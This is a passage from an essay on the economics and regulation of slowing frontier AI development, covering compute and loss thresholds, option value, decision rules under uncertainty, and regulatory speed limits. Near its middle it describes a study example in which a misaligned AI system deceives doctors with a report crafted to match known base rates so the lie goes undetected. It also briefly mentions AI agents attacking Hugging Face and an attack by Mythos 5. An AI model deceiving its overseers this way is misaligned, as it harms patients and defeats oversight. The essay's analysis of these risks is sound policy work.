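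Kaplan's figures also imply that inspection would be harder. In a LessWrong post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that Plan A relies on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use the latest algorithms. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters sooner. A commenter cautioned in reply that Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more than 10^26 operations, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of its releases.

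In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, alongside other measurements, to limit development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would account for improvements in algorithms as well as in hardware. But it would not account for what a model learns in later training, such as how to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but wrote that a full system would have to compensate for the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

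Another approach is to measure the automation of research directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. If oversight worsened as automation rose, that would be closer to the danger that the June and July statements describe than any count of operations. Outsiders would have to check the figures, since a company near a limit would have a reason to measure in its own favor. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators the access they need to check the figures.

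Pachocki's proposal also usefully specifies when development may continue. Carlsmith likewise prefers a series of checks, each with a standard that developers can meet, to a single long pause. He warns against demanding near-certainty before restarting, because people die and other catastrophes can happen during the delay. He roughly estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts only threats to humanity's survival or ordinary deaths as well.

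### When regulators should wait

The argument for keeping options open also applies to regulation. A law can be hard to repeal, and a government that waits may learn enough to write a better one. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Changing that threshold would have required a new law. A few months after the governor vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

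The running case shows when this is a good reason to wait. Suppose a rule would delay each of ten successive models by one period. All ten have the same probability of misalignment, either 3% or 10%, and the government learns which after the first. As before, there is an 80% chance that the probability is 3%.

| Policy | Expected gain over having no rule |
|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | 28.8 |
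| Wait until after the first model, then decide | 57.6 |
| Adopt a rule now that can be repealed after the first model | 60.5 |

If the rule would be permanent, the government should wait, because acting now would probably leave it stuck with a delay that does more harm than good. If it can repeal the rule later, it should act at once. Even a permanent rule is better than waiting if a misaligned first model would cause a loss of more than about 611, rather than the 500 assumed here.

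Legislators can make rules easier to change by letting an agency update technical definitions, by writing conditional rules or by setting an expiry date. But agencies answer less directly to voters than legislators do, and if officials can easily tighten a rule, companies can also lobby them to loosen it.

A ban on regulation can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because Congress passes so few laws (only 27 in 2023) that it probably wouldn't have lifted the ban or replaced the state rules. They favor waiting to override state laws until the federal government has decided what should replace them.

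Neither too little regulation nor too much is always the easier mistake to correct. Too little could allow a catastrophe that no later law can undo. But strict rules can also lead to deaths, as Winter and Bullock argue happened when heavy regulation of nuclear power prolonged the use of dirtier fuels. Spending on inspectors and testing is much easier to defend because it is easier to reverse. If AI turns out to be safe, the government will have lost some money and can close the inspection office.

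### Powers that are misused or never used

Regulators who are given the power to slow AI development may use it when it isn't needed, as Bullock (2026) concedes in a summary of the essay. A government can do little harm with an office that reads safety reports, but if it has the authority to halt a company's work, it could use that authority to punish a critic or favour a competitor. Winter and Bullock cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. They think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company over a contract negotiation, but add that a government might need to take the same steps in a real emergency.

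Mechanisms for slowing AI development carry greater risks when they are international. Carlsmith worries most that they could concentrate power, especially if one country used military superiority to enforce them or if all frontier development moved into a single project. He also fears that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and setting an end date for their powers.

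The opposite failure is that nobody uses the means to slow development. Companies often continue projects they had agreed to end, and a government could face similar pressure if a pause would hurt investors, voters or its position against a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk starting one alone. If every government reasons the same way, a treaty could provide excellent monitoring and still never lead to a pause.

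Both failures reduce the 6.4 that the brakes are worth in the running case. Suppose the government uses them only half the time when a delay is justified, and misuses them 10% of the time when it isn't. If each misuse causes a loss of M, the brakes are worth

0.5 × 6.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 × M = 3.2 − 0.08M.

The means to slow development do more harm than good if M is above 40, even if they cost nothing to build. An unnecessary one-period delay loses only 4.4, so the harm from ordinary overcaution would stay well below that limit. Lasting political abuse could exceed it, which is a reason to restrict what officials may do with the power as well as when they may use it. For example, a law could let them delay every model above a given capability for a few months, without letting them single out one company or take over its models.

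## Decisions without reliable probabilities

Almost every result in the running case depends on an invented 10% probability of misalignment. A real developer or government may have no figure it could defend. Traders in financial options can often agree on an option's price while disagreeing about the probabilities, but their method has three requirements, and misalignment meets none of them.

### What option pricing needs

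If a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 next month, an option to buy it then for 100 will pay 20 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. Ignoring interest, a trader can get the same payoffs by borrowing 60 and buying two-thirds of a share. If the price rises, that holding is worth 80, which leaves 20 after the trader repays the loan. If the price falls, it is worth 60, just enough to repay the loan.

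This copy of the option costs 66.7 − 60 = 6.7. The option must cost 6.7 too, or traders could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the other. The calculation doesn't use the chance of a rise, so traders who disagree about that chance will still agree on the price.

The method first requires a traded asset, or a portfolio of them, that copies the option's payoffs. Sometimes only part of the risk can be copied this way. The owner of an oil field can hedge against changes in the oil price by trading futures contracts, but no security's payoff depends on how fast oil flows from one particular reservoir. In *Valuing Oil Properties*, Smith and McCardle (1998) therefore use market prices for the oil-price risk and the owner's own probabilities for the flow-rate risk.

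As with the reservoir, no asset pays out when a particular model proves to be misaligned. Shares in its developer would probably fall, but they also fall for many other reasons, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no market in which to collect a payout.

The second requirement is that the uncertainty has a known form. The share in the example has only two possible future prices, and the formula for data centres assumes a measurable volatility. Analysts can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but misalignment has no comparable record. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can even list the catastrophes that frontier AI might cause. By contrast, a regulator worried that a new drug harms the liver knows what liver damage looks like.

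Finally, the possible loss has to be bounded. Someone who buys an option can lose only what they paid for it, but nobody knows how much a misaligned model could destroy.

Any figure for the option value of holding back a model is therefore calculated from a judgment about probabilities. The value of 72 for waiting follows from a 10% risk, but if the developer should have used 30%, there is no market to correct the estimate.

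### When volatility stops being an advantage

Greater volatility raises the value of an ordinary option. If the share will be worth 140 or 80 instead of 120 or 90, the option pays 40 or nothing, and its price doubles to 13.3. The holder gains from the larger rise and loses nothing from the larger fall, because it can decline to exercise the option.

The same thing happens in the running case if the developer learns whether the model is aligned before deploying it. If the loss from misalignment rises from 500 to 1,000 and the period-two yield of an aligned model rises from 80 to about 135.6, the NPV of deploying now stays at 40, but the value of waiting rises from 72 to 0.9 × 135.6 = 122. The larger loss doesn't reduce the value of waiting, because the developer won't deploy a model it knows is misaligned.

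A developer that can learn only from a pilot is in a different position. The earlier pilot with a tenth of the users was worth 73.8 − 50k, where k is the fraction of the full loss that the pilot itself can cause. With the wider stakes it is worth 123.8 − 100k, so the extra volatility adds

50 × (1 − k).

If the pilot can do no harm, the extra volatility adds the full 50. If giving a few customers access is enough to cause the whole catastrophe, k is 1 and the extra volatility adds nothing, because the developer has already risked the loss by the time it can decline full release. Greater uncertainty makes such a pilot worse if the possible loss grows without a matching gain.

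### A risk anywhere from 1% to 30%

A decision-maker without probabilities can use a rule that doesn't need them, such as maximin or minimax regret. Maximin chooses the act with the best worst case. Minimax regret chooses the act whose largest regret across the range of probabilities is smallest. An act's regret at a given probability is the value of the best act at that probability minus the act's own value.

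Let the probability of misalignment in the running case lie anywhere from 1% to 30%, with no reason to favour any figure in between. The worst cases then always fall at one end of the range:

| What the developer does | Value at 1% | Value at 30% | Worst regret if waiting reveals the truth | Worst regret if waiting reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys now | 94 | −80 | 136 | 80 |
| Waits and deploys only an aligned model | 79.2 | 56 | 14.8 | Not possible |
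| Waits and deploys regardless | 74.2 | −94 | 150 | 94 |
| Never deploys | 0 | 0 | 94 | 94 |

If waiting reveals the truth, both rules choose to wait. The worst value of waiting is 56, and its worst regret is only 14.8, which is what the developer gives up by waiting if the risk turns out to be 1%. The developer can make this choice without settling the probability of misalignment.

If waiting reveals nothing, the rules lead to different choices. Maximin favors never deploying, because getting nothing is better than risking an average loss of 80. Minimax regret favors deploying now, because the worst regret from doing so is 80, compared with 94 for never deploying. Maximin gives no weight to the possible gain of 94, while minimax regret treats missing a gain as seriously as suffering a loss of the same size. Many people would reject treating the two equally when the loss includes deaths.

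Minimax regret also favours partial release. If benefit and harm are both proportional to the number of users, permanently limiting the model to 54% of them reduces the worst regret to about 43.

If the test catches 60% of misaligned models, a developer that waits and follows the test gets 69.3 when the risk is 1% and −9.6 when it is 30%. This plan is best under minimax regret, with a maximum regret of 24.7. Under maximin, never deploying is still best, because at a 30% risk too many misaligned models pass the test.

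A compromise between these two rules and ordinary expected value is to put some weight on the best case and the rest on the worst. If waiting reveals nothing, a developer that gives the worst case a weight below 54% should deploy now. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) use such weights in *Friend or Foe* to decide how much information to give an AI system that may be misaligned.

In one example, a risky treatment would help 40% of patients and harm the rest. Treating a patient it helps scores +1, and treating one it harms scores −1. The AI system receives a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how the trait relates to the need for treatment. An aligned system could identify the 40% who need it, for an average gain of 0.4 per patient. A misaligned one could report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment, although none of them do. The doctors can't detect the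 lie because the report matches the known overall rate of 40%, and treating the whole larger group causes an average loss of 0.6 per patient.

Fudenberg and Liang find that a designer who puts enough weight on the worst case should give the system no information, while one who puts enough weight on the best case should trust it fully. For weights in between, the designer can limit the system's influence. For example, if only a quarter of patients need treatment and the system receives a trait that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause the mistreatment of at most 1%. This is a kind of pilot in which k is small, but only because doctors make the decisions and the system has no other way to act.

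### When doubt about the odds favours waiting

Economists often call deep uncertainty Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and distinguish it from risk, where the probabilities are known. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002; journal version 2007) found that risk and Knightian uncertainty change the value of an investment opportunity in opposite directions, but that both favour waiting.

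Their firm owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. Invented figures show the effect. The factory costs 100 and earns 20 in the first period, then 160 in a boom or 60 in a slump. A firm that waits will build only in a boom. Ignoring interest, the two plans have these values:

| What the firm believes | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| A boom has a 50% chance | 30 | 30 |
| The same chance, but profits will be 180 or 40 | 30 | 40 |
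| The chance of a boom is anywhere from 40% to 60% | 20 | 24 |

The second row adds risk, which makes the patent more valuable because the firm can decline to build in a slump. The third row adds Knightian uncertainty, and the firm assumes the worst probability, 40%. This reduces the patent's value to 24, but it reduces the value of building at once even more. Waiting loses less because part of its value comes from not building in a slump, and that part doesn't depend on how profitable the factory would be.

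The same pattern appears in the running case. When a cautious developer's risk estimate changes from a known 10% to a range that reaches 30%, the value of waiting to learn the truth falls from 72 to 56, but the value of deploying now falls further, from 40 to −80. The advantage of waiting therefore grows from 32 to 136.

Maximin favours waiting when the developer is unsure about the consequences of release, but it favours release when the developer is unsure what will happen during the wait. Suppose the 10% is reliable, but the chance q that a rival deploys first could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Waiting is then worth 72 − 122q to the developer, which is only 11 in the worst case. Deploying now is worth 40, so maximin favours deploying now.

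### Losses without a known limit

The maximin and minimax regret calculations both still used an assumed loss of 500 from a misaligned model. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examines what happens when nobody can put a limit on the loss.

Weitzman's argument concerns fat tails, where the probability of an event falls unusually slowly as its size increases. People learn about the chance of a disaster mostly from experience, which includes few or no extreme disasters. The uncertainty that remains after they have used all the evidence correctly makes the tail fatter. Weitzman averaged 22 studies, allowed for the release of methane and other gases from warming soils, and put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

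If society is averse to risk and the tail is fat enough, the expected value of one more unit of income in reserve becomes infinite. To get a usable answer, Weitzman had to impose a limit based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. The result depends heavily on that limit.

A simpler example without risk aversion shows why. Suppose a misaligned model always causes a loss of at least 100, and the chance that the loss exceeds any larger amount x is 100/x. One misaligned model in ten then causes a loss above 1,000, and one in 10,000 causes a loss above a million. Each tenfold increase in the largest loss counted adds about 230 to the average loss, so the average is infinite.

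If the analyst caps losses at 10,000, the average loss is about 560, and deploying at a 10% risk of misalignment has an NPV of 34. If the cap is a million, the average loss is about 1,020 and the NPV is −12. The decision depends on losses so rare that no developer could learn their frequency from experience. Waiting to learn whether the model is misaligned is worth 72 under either cap, because a developer that waits never suffers the loss.

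In a reply written for discussion, Nordhaus (2010) stressed that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and society's risk aversion. In the simplified example, a slightly thinner tail makes the average loss finite. If the chance of a loss exceeding x is (100/x)^1.25, the average loss is 500, as in the running case.

Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. He thought other mathematical forms would lead to similar conclusions, and he found it "peculiar and disturbing" that standard cost-benefit analysis seemed unaffected by extreme possibilities.

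That complaint still holds despite Nordhaus's objection, because a finite average can depend mostly on events that nobody has seen. But if both releasing and withholding a model could end in catastrophe, an infinite expected loss can't be used to argue for caution, because two infinite losses can't be ranked.

### A limit that works whatever the developer knows

Regulation is also harder because the developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a policy that works whatever the developer may learn. In their setup, a developer expands an irreversible technology step by step. The developer is more willing than society to take risks, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm, and the regulator doesn't know how much more willing.

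The 2025 revision's solution is an adaptive sandbox. The developer may expand untaxed up to a limit, but not beyond it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and moves the limit as its information changes.

This guarantees that society does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator made every decision using only its own information. If the developer stops before the limit, it has seen evidence that makes further expansion unattractive even to a company that likes risk, so a more cautious regulator with the same evidence would have stopped too. If the developer reaches the limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen.

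In the running case, a regulator that believes the risk is 10% and expects to learn nothing more would allow full release at once, which is worth 40. Society gets that 40 if the developer knows no more than the regulator. If the developer privately knows whether the model is aligned, and bears enough of the harm to hold back a misaligned one, society gets 0.9 × 100 = 90.

The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As time passes without a disaster, the developer becomes just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. In the running case, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would deploy in period two at any risk below about 62%, whereas society should accept at most 14%. If a period without a disaster lowered the developer's estimate from 65% to 60%, the developer would deploy when it would otherwise have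 held back, at an expected loss to society of 268.

Without a hard limit, the worst-case loss can grow indefinitely as the technology expands, if harm grows fast enough relative to benefit. Subsidies inside the limit make matters worse, because they give the developer a reason to ignore bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found regulators had become uncritical supporters of the companies they selected.

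The latest version of the theory, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), adds evidence that arrives with time. The regulator caps how far the developer may expand in each period. The guarantee holds for any way of learning, through use or waiting, that leaves the developer at least as well informed as the regulator. It also covers side effects that appear only after both wide use and a long time. The developer may stay below the cap, which preserves its option to stop if bad news arrives later.

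The result still holds if waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer. Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon midway, provided the number of possible technology levels is finite. Gan's pacing plan has a related aim, since it works for any level of safety research productivity above a minimum.

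The guarantee has an important gap because the regulator needs its own probability to set the limit. A regulator that puts the risk at 10% would allow full release, but one that puts it at 20% would allow none. A regulator that could say only that the risk lies between 1% and 30% could not use the theory to choose a limit.

The assumption that the developer always knows at least as much as the regulator can also be wrong. For example, AISI, a government body, told Anthropic about the attack by Mythos 5 in July 2026. A regulator can close such a gap by sharing what it finds.

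Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In the June 2026 version, a month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, they also judged that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

### The legal case for maximin

Many legal scholars who study how to regulate unquantifiable dangers hold that policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case when a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the probability. Tokson (2024) applies this view to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting for precise numbers, and notes that governments already act on rough estimates of the dangers of climate change and pandemics.

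Tokson was responding to the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. By his account, they argue that the state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for history to be a guide.

Tokson replies that people can estimate the probability of each part of such a scenario from precedents and multiply the estimates. Tokson's precedents are that computers already outperform people in narrow fields such as chess, that existing AI systems have pursued unintended goals, and that more capable species have driven others to extinction.

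Multiplying probabilities doesn't remove much of the uncertainty, however. If each of three probabilities could be from 10% to 50%, their product could be from 0.1% to 12.5%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. The survey medians that Gan cites range from 5% to 10%, so whether most experts give at least a 10% chance depends on the survey and the question.

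Other legal writers object to acting early at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase even fast-moving technology, and that restraint preserves the conditions for freedom and equal justice. Its objection is partly to statutes aimed at particular technological threats, so it is weaker against general powers or spending on tests.

A more damaging objection to maximin is that delay has worst cases too. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes regulation as combining reduced risks with countervailing harms. In the running case, never deploying the model was safe only because its value was always zero. If withholding the model could lead to an average loss of more than 80, perhaps because it would have helped to stop a pandemic, and waiting would reveal nothing, maximin would favor deploying now. Tokson accepts that regulation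 may be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweigh its benefits, but maximin compares only the worst outcomes described for each option.

The choice also depends on how wide a range of probabilities the decision-maker considers. If waiting reveals nothing, lowering the top of the range from 30% to 15% changes the maximin choice from never deploying to deploying now. Raising it from 30% to 33% changes the minimax regret choice from deploying now to never deploying. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* makes the same point about investment models that assume the worst case, where the figure used depends only on which outcomes are considered possible. These rules still require the decision-maker to judge probabilities when setting the ends of the range.

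Waiting for decisive news is much less sensitive. If the bottom of the range is 1%, waiting is the best choice under both rules whenever the top is above about 7%. Disagreement over probabilities therefore matters most when tests provide little information.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a more systematic way to choose which possibilities to consider. One team would write detailed scenarios of catastrophe, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. As a precedent, the US government's terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The process would bring in dangers that analysts had not imagined, and could also reduce excessive fear by making them quantify far-fetched ones. For a fair comparison between deploying a model and withholding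 it, the scenarios should include disasters that the model would have prevented.
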